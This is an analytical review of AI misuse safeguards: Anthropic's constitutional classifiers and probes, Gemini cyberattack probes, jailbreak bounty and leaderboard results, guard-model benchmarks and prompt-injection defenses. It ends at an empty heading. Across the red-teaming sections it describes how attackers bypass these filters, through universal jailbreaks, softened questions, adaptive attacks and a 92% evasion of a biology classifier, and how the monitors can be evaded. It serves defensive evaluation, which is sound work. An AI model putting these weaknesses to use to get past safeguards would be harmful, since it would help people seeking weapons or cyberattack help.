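*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, developed to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The chemical weapons version permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals.

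The training data is synthetic. A model without safety training writes questions for every category on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Automated steps translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model generates further attacks. Anthropic adds a large pool of ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms. Its staff can cover a new danger by adding a category to the list and generating more data.

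Two language models are fine-tuned on this material to serve as classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier estimates, after each token Claude writes, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. When the estimate passes a threshold, generation stops.

The main target was the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a novice needs many correct answers in a row to make a weapon and can't check whether each one is correct. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting full detail at each step, so the chance of getting it at all ten independent steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A real attacker could raise the odds by retrying a failed step or looking the answer up elsewhere.

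Anthropic tested two versions of its misuse classifier. One was a prototype, which people attacked through a bounty program run with the security company HackerOne. The program offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the result applies to a filter too strict for commercial use.

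The second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content, and Anthropic tested it with automated attacks. The share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%; *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the same work, gives the lower figure as 4.4%. The classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The starting figure of 86% depends heavily on how Anthropic chose the prompts, because it first removed those that failed even on a model without safety training. On a sample of prompts from the bounty program, only about 14% succeeded against Claude's safety training alone, and the prototype's two classifiers cut that to 0.5%. Many participants had softened their questions to get past the filters, which made the answers less harmful. The classifiers cut successful attacks by a factor of about 20 in one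 comparison and nearly 30 in the other, so the relative reduction varied less than the success rates.

Another published figure, 0.38%, is the increase in refusals over Claude's existing refusal rate. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the second version raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic adds that the increase was not statistically significant.

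In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model with eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who passed at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours in total on the challenge. Unlike real attackers, they had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of repairing weaknesses as they appeared.

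### Judging the answer together with the question

The first design judged the prompt and the answer separately, and in further tests red-teamers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges each new part of the answer in the context of the question. For example, an answer that begins "mix the second ingredient in slowly" could be a recipe for pancakes or for poison, and the classifier needs the question to tell which.

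The exchange classifier first evaluates the prompt alone, then rechecks the exchange as each batch of tokens arrives. Anthropic didn't need a new training method because its existing input classifier worked well as an exchange classifier. The safeguard used 50% more compute, since a larger model now had to process the output as well.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one in a cascade. The first stage can have a high false-alarm rate because it never refuses requests itself.

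The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one, and it escalates about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units.

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of this, or 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The cascade should reduce compute by a factor of 2.3 compared with running the large classifier on everything. The measured reduction relative to the original exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4, but a factor of 3 came from an updated and better-optimized large classifier. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, so running two stages probably adds some compute that this simple sum omits.

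Escalating fewer exchanges would not help much, since the total would fall by only 23% even if the first stage escalated nothing. A large saving required a first stage that used much less compute.

### How the probe works

The cheaper first stage is an activation probe, which reads Claude's internal states. While Claude processes token number *t*, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. The probe joins these lists into one long list *ψ*ₜ, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds the results to a constant:

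*z*ₜ = *w* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*.

The score *z*ₜ converts to a probability of harm, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ)), so a score of zero means 50%. Probes take very little computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A raw score can jump on a single odd word. In training, the probe therefore uses the average of the last 16 scores:

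*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Suppose one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2 each. That token alone would give a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average of all sixteen is −1.4, which gives about 20%. In live use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

Training also has to deal with labels that apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences, and an ordinary training method would teach the probe that those sentences are suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each position by

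exp(*z̄*ₜ / *τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ / *τ*),

where the sum runs over all positions in the exchange and *τ* is a constant that they set to 1. If the smoothed scores at three positions in a harmful exchange are −3, −3 and 2, the last position gets 98.7% of the weight, and the harmless opening has almost no effect on what the probe learns. In a harmless exchange, the same rule concentrates the penalty on the highest score. This suits a streaming filter, where one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

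On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed, better than the small external classifier and almost as good as the large one. Dropping the smoothing, dropping the weighting and reading fewer layers each made it worse. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so it probably flags chemists and biologists by mistake more often than other users.

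### The combined system and its flag rate

The final system runs the probe on every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the large external classifier checks the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

*z*_final = 0.55 *z*_probe + 0.45 *z*_classifier.

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4 give a combined score of −0.7, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a mildly positive probe score. Combining the two helps because their errors overlap less than those of two external classifiers, so they are less likely to miss the same misuse. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for their comparisons using the test data, which inflates the combination's results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

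Anthropic ran this system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. It used 3.5% as much computation as the first design. If that design still added about 23.7% to the model's computation, the new one adds about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

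The same post describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues make the same comparison and call the 0.38% a refusal rate. However, the two figures come from different months, models and constitutions. A better comparison uses their rebuilt version of the first design, with thresholds set on the same public chat data as the later exchange classifier. That version refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop to 0.05% is about 30%. Two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

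Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper reports the share of all traffic flagged and does not separate harmless requests from harmful ones. False alarms can therefore be at most 500 per million requests, but precision, the share of flagged requests that are actually harmful, could be almost anything.

### How much a count of two can show

Cunningham and colleagues counted the "high-risk vulnerabilities" in each of the four systems. These are attacks that got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table adds 95% intervals for the rates, calculated from the counts.

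| System | High-risk findings | Red-team queries | Findings per 100,000 queries (95% interval) | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

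The intervals treat findings as rare, independent events, so the count follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number of findings is *μ*, the probability of exactly *k* is

e^(−*μ*) *μ*^*k* / *k*!.

If the expected number of findings, *μ*, is 7.2, the probability of 2 or fewer findings is 2.5%, and if *μ* is 0.24, the probability of 2 or more is also 2.5%. A count of 2 is therefore compatible with any *μ* from 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range. At the first design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four findings, which is well inside that range.

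Cunningham and colleagues report that the exchange classifier more than halved the rate of findings. But if the two systems were equally easy to beat, the exchange classifier would still have 2 or fewer of the 15 findings about a quarter of the time. A gap as large as the one between the first design and the final system would appear by chance about 15% of the time. The three later systems together have 8 findings in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce so few about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the new designs as a group are harder to beat, but the counts are too small to rank them.

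The true uncertainty is wider. One skilled person can send thousands of related queries, so the queries are not independent attempts. The tests also differed in ways unrelated to the classifiers. The four systems guarded three different Claude models. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced half the questions, gave participants the old ones with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. The query count included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This rule was meant to exclude people using the free access for other work, but it could also exclude an attacker who rarely set off the classifier. A firmer comparison would assign the same attackers at random to different systems.

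Red-teamers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and made one high-risk finding, which took 30 hours. No participant got all eight answers at half detail or better. Such a result does not rule out universal jailbreaks. The bounty program also found no jailbreak of the two-stage cascade that matched an unguarded model on every question, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

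Grading adds another source of error. A language model compares each answer with a list of details that an unguarded model would give. In the first bounty program, Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring answers earned points for their length or answered a milder question than the one set, so a high score did not always mean useful help with a weapon. They add that the grader had trouble distinguishing general knowledge from actionable instructions, which could make scores too high or too low.

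Red-teaming can also find faults that testing the classifier alone would miss. One participant in the first program seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 tokens reach the user after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are often hard to tell apart from harmless requests. A programmer who asks for a review of weak points in code may want to fix them or exploit them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). These probes cover only the prompt and the earlier conversation, whereas Anthropic's also cover the answer. The work informed the probes Google now uses in live Gemini products.

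Long prompts were the main obstacle. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt can miss a short harmful passage. If 100 tokens score 5 and the other 999,900 score −1, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. In the tests, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of attacks placed in long prompts. A probe that learned how much weight to give each token missed 88%.

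Using the highest score instead of the average creates the opposite problem, because a million tokens offer a million chances of a false alarm. One such probe missed no attacks in long prompts but wrongly flagged 44% of ordinary long ones. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a middle course. For the ten tokens ending at position *t*, it computes the weighted average

*v̄*ₜ = Σ *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σ *α*ⱼ,

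where *v*ⱼ is a token's score and *α*ⱼ is its learned weight, and then takes the highest *v̄*ₜ in the prompt. A harmful passage can no longer vanish in a long prompt, and one odd token has less influence. This probe missed 3.0% of attacks in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, although it had trained only on short ones. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

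Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to a full language model. Anthropic's final system runs a second check on every high score. Google's design saves computation on obvious attacks, but no second check can correct the probe when an extreme score is wrong.

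Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade that runs a probe and sends 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of its cost. These results may come from different settings, because sending 8% of prompts to Flash at the average price would cost about one twelfth as much as sending them all. Alternatively, the prompts sent to Flash may have been shorter than average. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings.

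In choosing thresholds and comparing methods, Kramár and colleagues used an overall error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. A filter can therefore have a low overall error and still miss many attacks. The selected probe had an overall error of 2.6%, but it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to look harmless. Flash had an overall error of 2.0% and missed 14% and 21% of these attacks, respectively. The paper also states that one version of the probe outperformed all the language models, but that version's overall error was 2.5%, higher than Flash's.

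### Attackers who adapt

Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes approach in response to the defense. They summarize Nasr and colleagues (2025) as finding that attackers who know a defense and adapt to it can bypass most existing guardrails.

Getting past a filter tends to make the model less capable, which had been reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly in normal use, but only 32% under one jailbreak and 49% under the other. They warned that the size of the gap suggested attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce capability less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that a well-resourced attacker can now evade Anthropic's deployed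 biology classifier at least 92% of the time, with a loss of capability below 5%. The test used only 25 prompts, but the result was statistically significant on three Claude models.

The classifiers are still useful, because an attack that takes expertise and automated search is beyond many people who would otherwise misuse a model. But the result "no universal jailbreak found" applies only to a particular group of attackers working by hand for a limited time. Companies can update the classifiers in response to new attacks, and researchers are trying safeguards that do more than block the answer. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) turns constitution-based training text into small additions to a model that steer it away from harmful behavior while the conversation continues. It notes that robust safeguards of this type have been difficult to build.

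### An outside comparison of four companies

The research organization FAR.AI, which has also red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers, tested models from four companies in June and July 2026 for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. It assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from a stock of known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, four on weapons and one on cyberattacks.

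| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert choice (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

The gap between the two pairs is far too large to be chance. Some companies had not matched the protection their competitors already offered, and an attacker can choose the weakest product. Newer models are not always safer. In biology, the expert's set contained ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5.

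Even with no successes in 1,000 random draws, the true share of working combinations could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. FAR.AI estimates that its techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could work and the test could have missed them all. The test also excluded all methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, the type that defeated Anthropic's classifier in the biology test.

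The automatic grader's errors probably lowered the counts. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, compared with human labels on 600 responses. If it missed successes at the same rate for every jailbreak, one that worked on 95% of requests would have a measured success rate of about 73% and would not count as universal.

FAR.AI tested complete products, so its figures don't separate the contribution of classifiers to Claude's or GPT's jailbreak resistance from that of safety training and any other defenses. The ranking also depends only on successful jailbreaks, so a model that refused nearly everything would rank first. Anthropic's prototype, which refused 44% of ordinary traffic, might have done so. Measuring how much Claude Fable 5's filters hinder ordinary users requires observing the filters in use.

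## Benchmark tests of off-the-shelf guard models

AI labs build classifiers to protect their own products. A company that builds an assistant on an open model is more likely to download a ready-made guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard or IBM's Granite Guardian, and choose it by published test scores. Those scores depend heavily on the test, so a guard can rank well on one and near the bottom on another.

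### How guard models learn and how testers score them

Developers usually make a guard model by fine-tuning an existing language model on texts labelled with the correct verdict. According to *RSafe* (2025), OpenAI trained its moderation classifier on over 150,000 labelled samples, some from production and some synthetic. GuardReasoner's training data contains 127,000 samples, with more than 460,000 written reasoning steps in total.

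A guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" also produces a score. Before writing its verdict, it assigns a number to every possible next token. If *u* is the number for "unsafe" and *s* the number for "safe", the probability of "unsafe", ignoring all other tokens, is

*p* = e^*u* / (e^*u* + e^*s*).

With *u* = 1.2 and *s* = 0.4, *p* is 69%, so a guard with a threshold of 50% flags the text.

Testers compare a guard model's verdicts with the labels in a benchmark. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports both F1 at the 50% threshold and AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. A guard can have a high AUPRC and a poor F1 if it ranks texts correctly but gives them all low scores. *RSafe* reports that Google's ShieldGemma beat Llama Guard by 10.8% in AUPRC, but that figure doesn't measure how well ShieldGemma works at its default setting.

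Changing a guard's blocking threshold can alter the results more than switching to another guard. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) rescored the saved verdicts of guards that grade each tool call an agent proposes. When the original guard blocked only calls graded level 4, 19.6% of attacks succeeded and 3.6% of harmless runs were wrongly blocked. Blocking calls graded level 2 or higher cut successful attacks to 3.2% but raised wrongly blocked harmless runs to 14.6%. The stricter rule also eliminated one improved guard's lead over another.

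### A test with new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped only 6.5 points from the public prompts to the new ones, which Young considers the best generalization of the group.

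Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. By Young's totals, 500 of the public prompts were harmless, as were 10 of the new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything scores well on harmless prompts, so its accuracy drops when there are few of them. The last two columns below, calculated from Young's totals, cover only harmful prompts. They give ranges because the paper does not report each guard's results on the ten harmless new prompts.

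| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is just as large when only harmful prompts are counted. Llama Guard's apparent 26-point loss nearly disappears, because it caught about a fifth of harmful prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian's small loss also disappears, but the model caught only about half the harmful prompts and misclassified 34% of the harmless ones. A small loss doesn't show that a guard is accurate, since one that flagged half of all messages at random would generalize equally well.

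Young suggests that public test prompts may have leaked into the guards' training data (contamination). He infers this from the drop in accuracy and acknowledges that his results can't prove it. The new prompts may have been harder, since many present a request as business or research. Young also notes that he may have favored styles he expected to succeed. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

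Some of the labels are also debatable. The prompts that guards were supposed to block appear to include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. They also include a plea for a late refund from someone whose grandmother has died. An online shop would want its assistant to answer that customer, even if it refuses the refund.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the prompt instead of judging it in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. Young warns that such a guard could itself become a source of harmful content, but in most applications the user never sees the guard's text, because software reads the verdict and discards the rest. The more likely danger is that the software treats an unreadable verdict as safe. Young seems to have counted unreadable verdicts as errors in the accuracy scores but left them out of a separate count of misses,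 which would explain why the paper gives the Granite guard a miss rate of about 50% in one place and 12.5% in another.

### Prompts, reasoning and answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can contain dangerous details that the answer leaves out. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and final answers. Its 5,000 complete exchanges came from giving 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese to four models, two of which had been altered to stop refusing. The guards' average F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on answers and 66.3% on reasoning.

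These averages are less impressive than they look, because slightly more than half the prompts were unsafe and a guard that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of roughly 70% or higher. Five of the 18 guards scored below that. The best guard on prompts, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. The best on reasoning, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 13.7% of unsafe reasoning and wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe reasoning. When the original request was in code, F1 on reasoning fell to 15% for PolyGuard-8B and 39% for YuFeng-XGuard-8B.

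Wu and colleagues found that LlamaGuard-2 and both sizes of ShieldGemma over-blocked heavily, with false positive rates much higher than their miss rates. The smaller ShieldGemma's result may be due to a fault in the setup. Its F1 on prompts was 49%, and a guard with such a low F1 and more false alarms than misses must flag safe prompts more often than unsafe ones, which is worse than guessing.

### The same guards in different tests

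*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the ICLR machine-learning conference, compared 14 open guards on 79,331 samples. Recall ranged from 84.0% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to 15.8% for MetaHateBERT, a small hate-speech classifier. The table compares guards that appeared in at least two of the three tests. The rates at which guards flagged harmless texts in Harsh and colleagues' test are calculated from the paper's published scores.

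| Guard | Young: harmful caught / harmless wrong | Harsh and colleagues: harmful caught / harmless flagged | Wu and colleagues: F1 on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B or 8B) | 82% / 9% | 84% / 46% | 88% |
| WildGuard 7B | 78% / 8% | 74% / 33% | 86% |
| Nemotron 8B | 45% / 10% | 77% / 31% | 86% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% / 6% | 45% / 12% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | not tested | 25% / 7% | 87% |

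ShieldGemma was permissive in two of these tests but blocked too much in the third. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard ranked 13th of 14 in one test but scored higher than most of the other models in another.

A guard model's benchmark score can depend partly on the wording around the tested text. ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard both judge content against a written guideline, which varies between testers. When Young tried seven prompt templates, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 49% to 69%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point.

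Testers also have to decide how to count verdicts other than "safe" and "unsafe". Qwen3Guard, for example, can label a text "controversial". Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, which put the guard first in their ranking by recall. Counting it as safe would have cut its recall from 84% to 47% and moved it to tenth place. They defend their choice by arguing that missing harmful content is worse than raising a false alarm. That may be right for a children's service, but the shop would lose customers if its guard flagged 46% of harmless messages.

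They also conclude that larger guards are no safer, and Young found that the smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 beat the larger ones. But the test can't isolate the effect of size, because it covers only 14 guards, which also differ in training data and policy.

### What the labels measure

About 85% of the samples that Harsh and colleagues used, including every safe one, come from the RealToxicityPrompts collection. An automatic toxicity scorer rated these texts from 0 to 1, and any text above 0.5 counted as unsafe. More than half of the texts (37,513 of 67,521) scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the cutoff to 0.6 would relabel 17,994 texts as safe and reduce Qwen3Guard's precision from 69% to 43%. Each score also averages a prompt with its continuation, but the test covered only prompts, so it may have penalized some guards for text they were not given.

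Labels from language models can have a different bias. In TRACE, three models voted on whether each text was safe, and people stepped in only when no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its vote. One of the three voters and two of the four models that wrote the texts belong to the Qwen family, as does Qwen3Guard. If Qwen models tend to classify the same texts as unsafe, Qwen3Guard could score higher without being more accurate, although the paper doesn't test for this.

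Human checks of dataset labels are often small. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) had two computer science students review 128 items from its dataset. One agreed with every label and the other with all but one. This is good evidence against frequent gross errors, but the students saw the existing labels and explanations, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the texts from scratch.

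Definitions of harm also differ between guard models. Nemotron's 23 categories include profanity, while ShieldGemma covers only sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. In Harsh and colleagues' test, Nemotron caught 85% of the profane texts and ShieldGemma 14%, mostly because ShieldGemma was built for a different policy. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2026) avoids fixed categories by training guards to apply rules that the user writes.

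The tests cover few languages. Young tested guards only in English, as did Harsh and colleagues. GuardBench, a public leaderboard, has more than 30,000 prompts each in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, but its model responses are only in English. *CHILLGuard* (2026) translated several foreign test sets into Chinese to test a Chinese guard. Translation is an easy way to test vocabulary, but it can't supply the slang, slurs and local references that appear in real Chinese messages.

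In TRACE, 17 of the 18 guards had a higher F1 on Chinese prompts than on English ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that guards are generally better at judging Chinese. A larger share of unsafe items in the Chinese set would also raise F1, so false positive and miss rates for each language would be better evidence.

Public tests lose their value when developers train on them. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a guard trained on harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a public set for measuring false alarms. Its developers soundly used other sets to measure its false alarms, but OR-Bench can no longer provide a fair comparison between that guard and its rivals. Outsiders often can't check for such overlap because, as *Safety Reconstructed* notes, some guards' training data is not public. The unsafe prompts in TRACE came from the S-Eval dataset, and several of that dataset's creators also worked on YuFeng-XGuard,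 one of the best guards in the test. This doesn't show that the guard trained on those prompts, but a buyer would want to ask whether it did.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Over-refusal benchmarks measure how often a guard flags acceptable requests that resemble dangerous ones. The most widely used, XSTest, has 250 handwritten safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard wrongly flagged 4.8% of them. That is 12 prompts, so the true rate on prompts of this kind could be from about 3% to 8%.

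Larger sets rely on synthetic prompts. *OR-Bench* has 80,000, and *Health-ORSC-Bench* (2026) has 31,920 about health. *Health-ORSC-Bench* automatically paraphrases harmful prompts into harmless ones, then uses language models to check the results. This makes a large test affordable, but if the checkers miss an unsafe prompt, any guard that correctly flags it is marked as raising a false alarm. Both sets primarily test chat models, though researchers also use *OR-Bench* on guards.

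False alarm rates on XSTest and OR-Bench shouldn't be applied directly to ordinary traffic. *PGuard* (2026) reports that different versions of its guard wrongly flagged an average of 6.1% to 15.4% of the prompts in those two sets, but stopped 3.7% to 5.1% of queries in real, harmless text traffic. At 3.7%, a service that received a million harmless requests a day would still stop about 37,000 of them.

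*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard-8B and an LLM judge as guards on six ordinary benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. Qwen3Guard-8B blocked nothing, while the LLM judge blocked between 17% and 54% of the tasks. On the coding benchmark, the judge's false alarms reduced accuracy by 24 points. Before replacing a guard model with a quickly written judge, a developer should test the judge on harmless tasks.

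Testing the guard together with the model it protects is also useful. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones. The model alone refused 8 of the harmless prompts, but 26 got no answer when a guard model was placed in front of it.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) shows how a guard can block helpful answers along with harmful ones. Three guards each caught more than 96% of 1,100 high-risk medical questions and wrongly blocked between 3.8% and 7.4% of 1,000 ordinary clinical ones. But one of the models they protected, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already handled nearly all the high-risk questions well without a guard. Adding Llama Guard reduced the model's unsafe responses from 1.6% to 0.1%, but also lowered its score for safe handling from 96.2 to 1.3. A person asking about a dangerous dose would have received a stock refusal instead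 of advice to call a doctor.

### Vendors' league tables

Independent tests deserve more weight than vendors' own comparisons because a vendor chooses the test sets, the thresholds and its rivals' settings. For example, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard with the labelling standards written for YuFeng-XGuard's own training data. Both guards therefore had the same definition of harm, but only YuFeng-XGuard had trained on it.

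Vendors can also select among independent results. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a benchmark from researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B was in the top three on GuardBench but came seventh of ten in Young's test, with an accuracy of 55.5%. Both results can be correct, since the tests used different prompts and Young penalized unreadable verdicts.

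*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reports a test that Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guard models were among those compared. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it published every prompt template, which lets others repeat the work.

Artificial Analysis's main score averages F1 over three test sets with very different shares of harmful prompts. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, while 44% of those in XSTest are unsafe. Because F1 depends on that share, a guard with the same error rates on both sets would score much lower on ToxicChat. A developer would learn more from the separate rates for misses and false alarms, which Artificial Analysis also publishes. Testing the guard on a few hundred labelled messages from the developer's own service would be more informative still.

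### Detecting prompt injection or limiting its effects

Detecting prompt injections differs from detecting harmful content because an injected instruction may look harmless. "Send the order confirmation to this address" is a normal request from a customer, but an attack if it appears in a product review that the assistant has retrieved. Telling the two apart requires knowing where the text came from and whether its author is entitled to give instructions.

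Published tests give little information about how often these detectors flag ordinary users' harmless messages. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared the published results for six defenses and found a usable false positive rate for only three. The results could not be ranked because they came from different samples and measures. One system, MCP-Guard, includes a detector with a reported accuracy of 96%, and its developers evaluated the system on 5,258 samples, half attacks and half harmless text. If that detector misclassified 4% of attacks and 4% of harmless messages, and one message in 1,000 carried an injection, only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

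The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully removed. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, a similar problem in databases, by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will treat a retrieved page only as data.

Some researchers therefore accept that injections will get through and restrict what the application can do after reading untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes several ways to do this. For example, an agent can commit to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injected instruction then can't add an action, but the agent also can't change its plan when a help page shows that a different step is needed.

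*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops this idea further with a system called CaMeL. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to find the order number in her latest email and cancel that order. One model, which sees only her request, writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the number and calls `cancel_order`. A second model reads the email and returns the number, but can't call tools. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, though it could still supply the wrong number. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and checks a rule before each tool call. The shop's rule might require the customer to confirm any cancellation whose order number came from an email.

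On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The guarantees depend on the rules developers write. They cover the assistant's actions but not the truth of what it tells the customer, so a false sentence on a retrieved page could still end up in a summary.

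## Experiments on flawed source data

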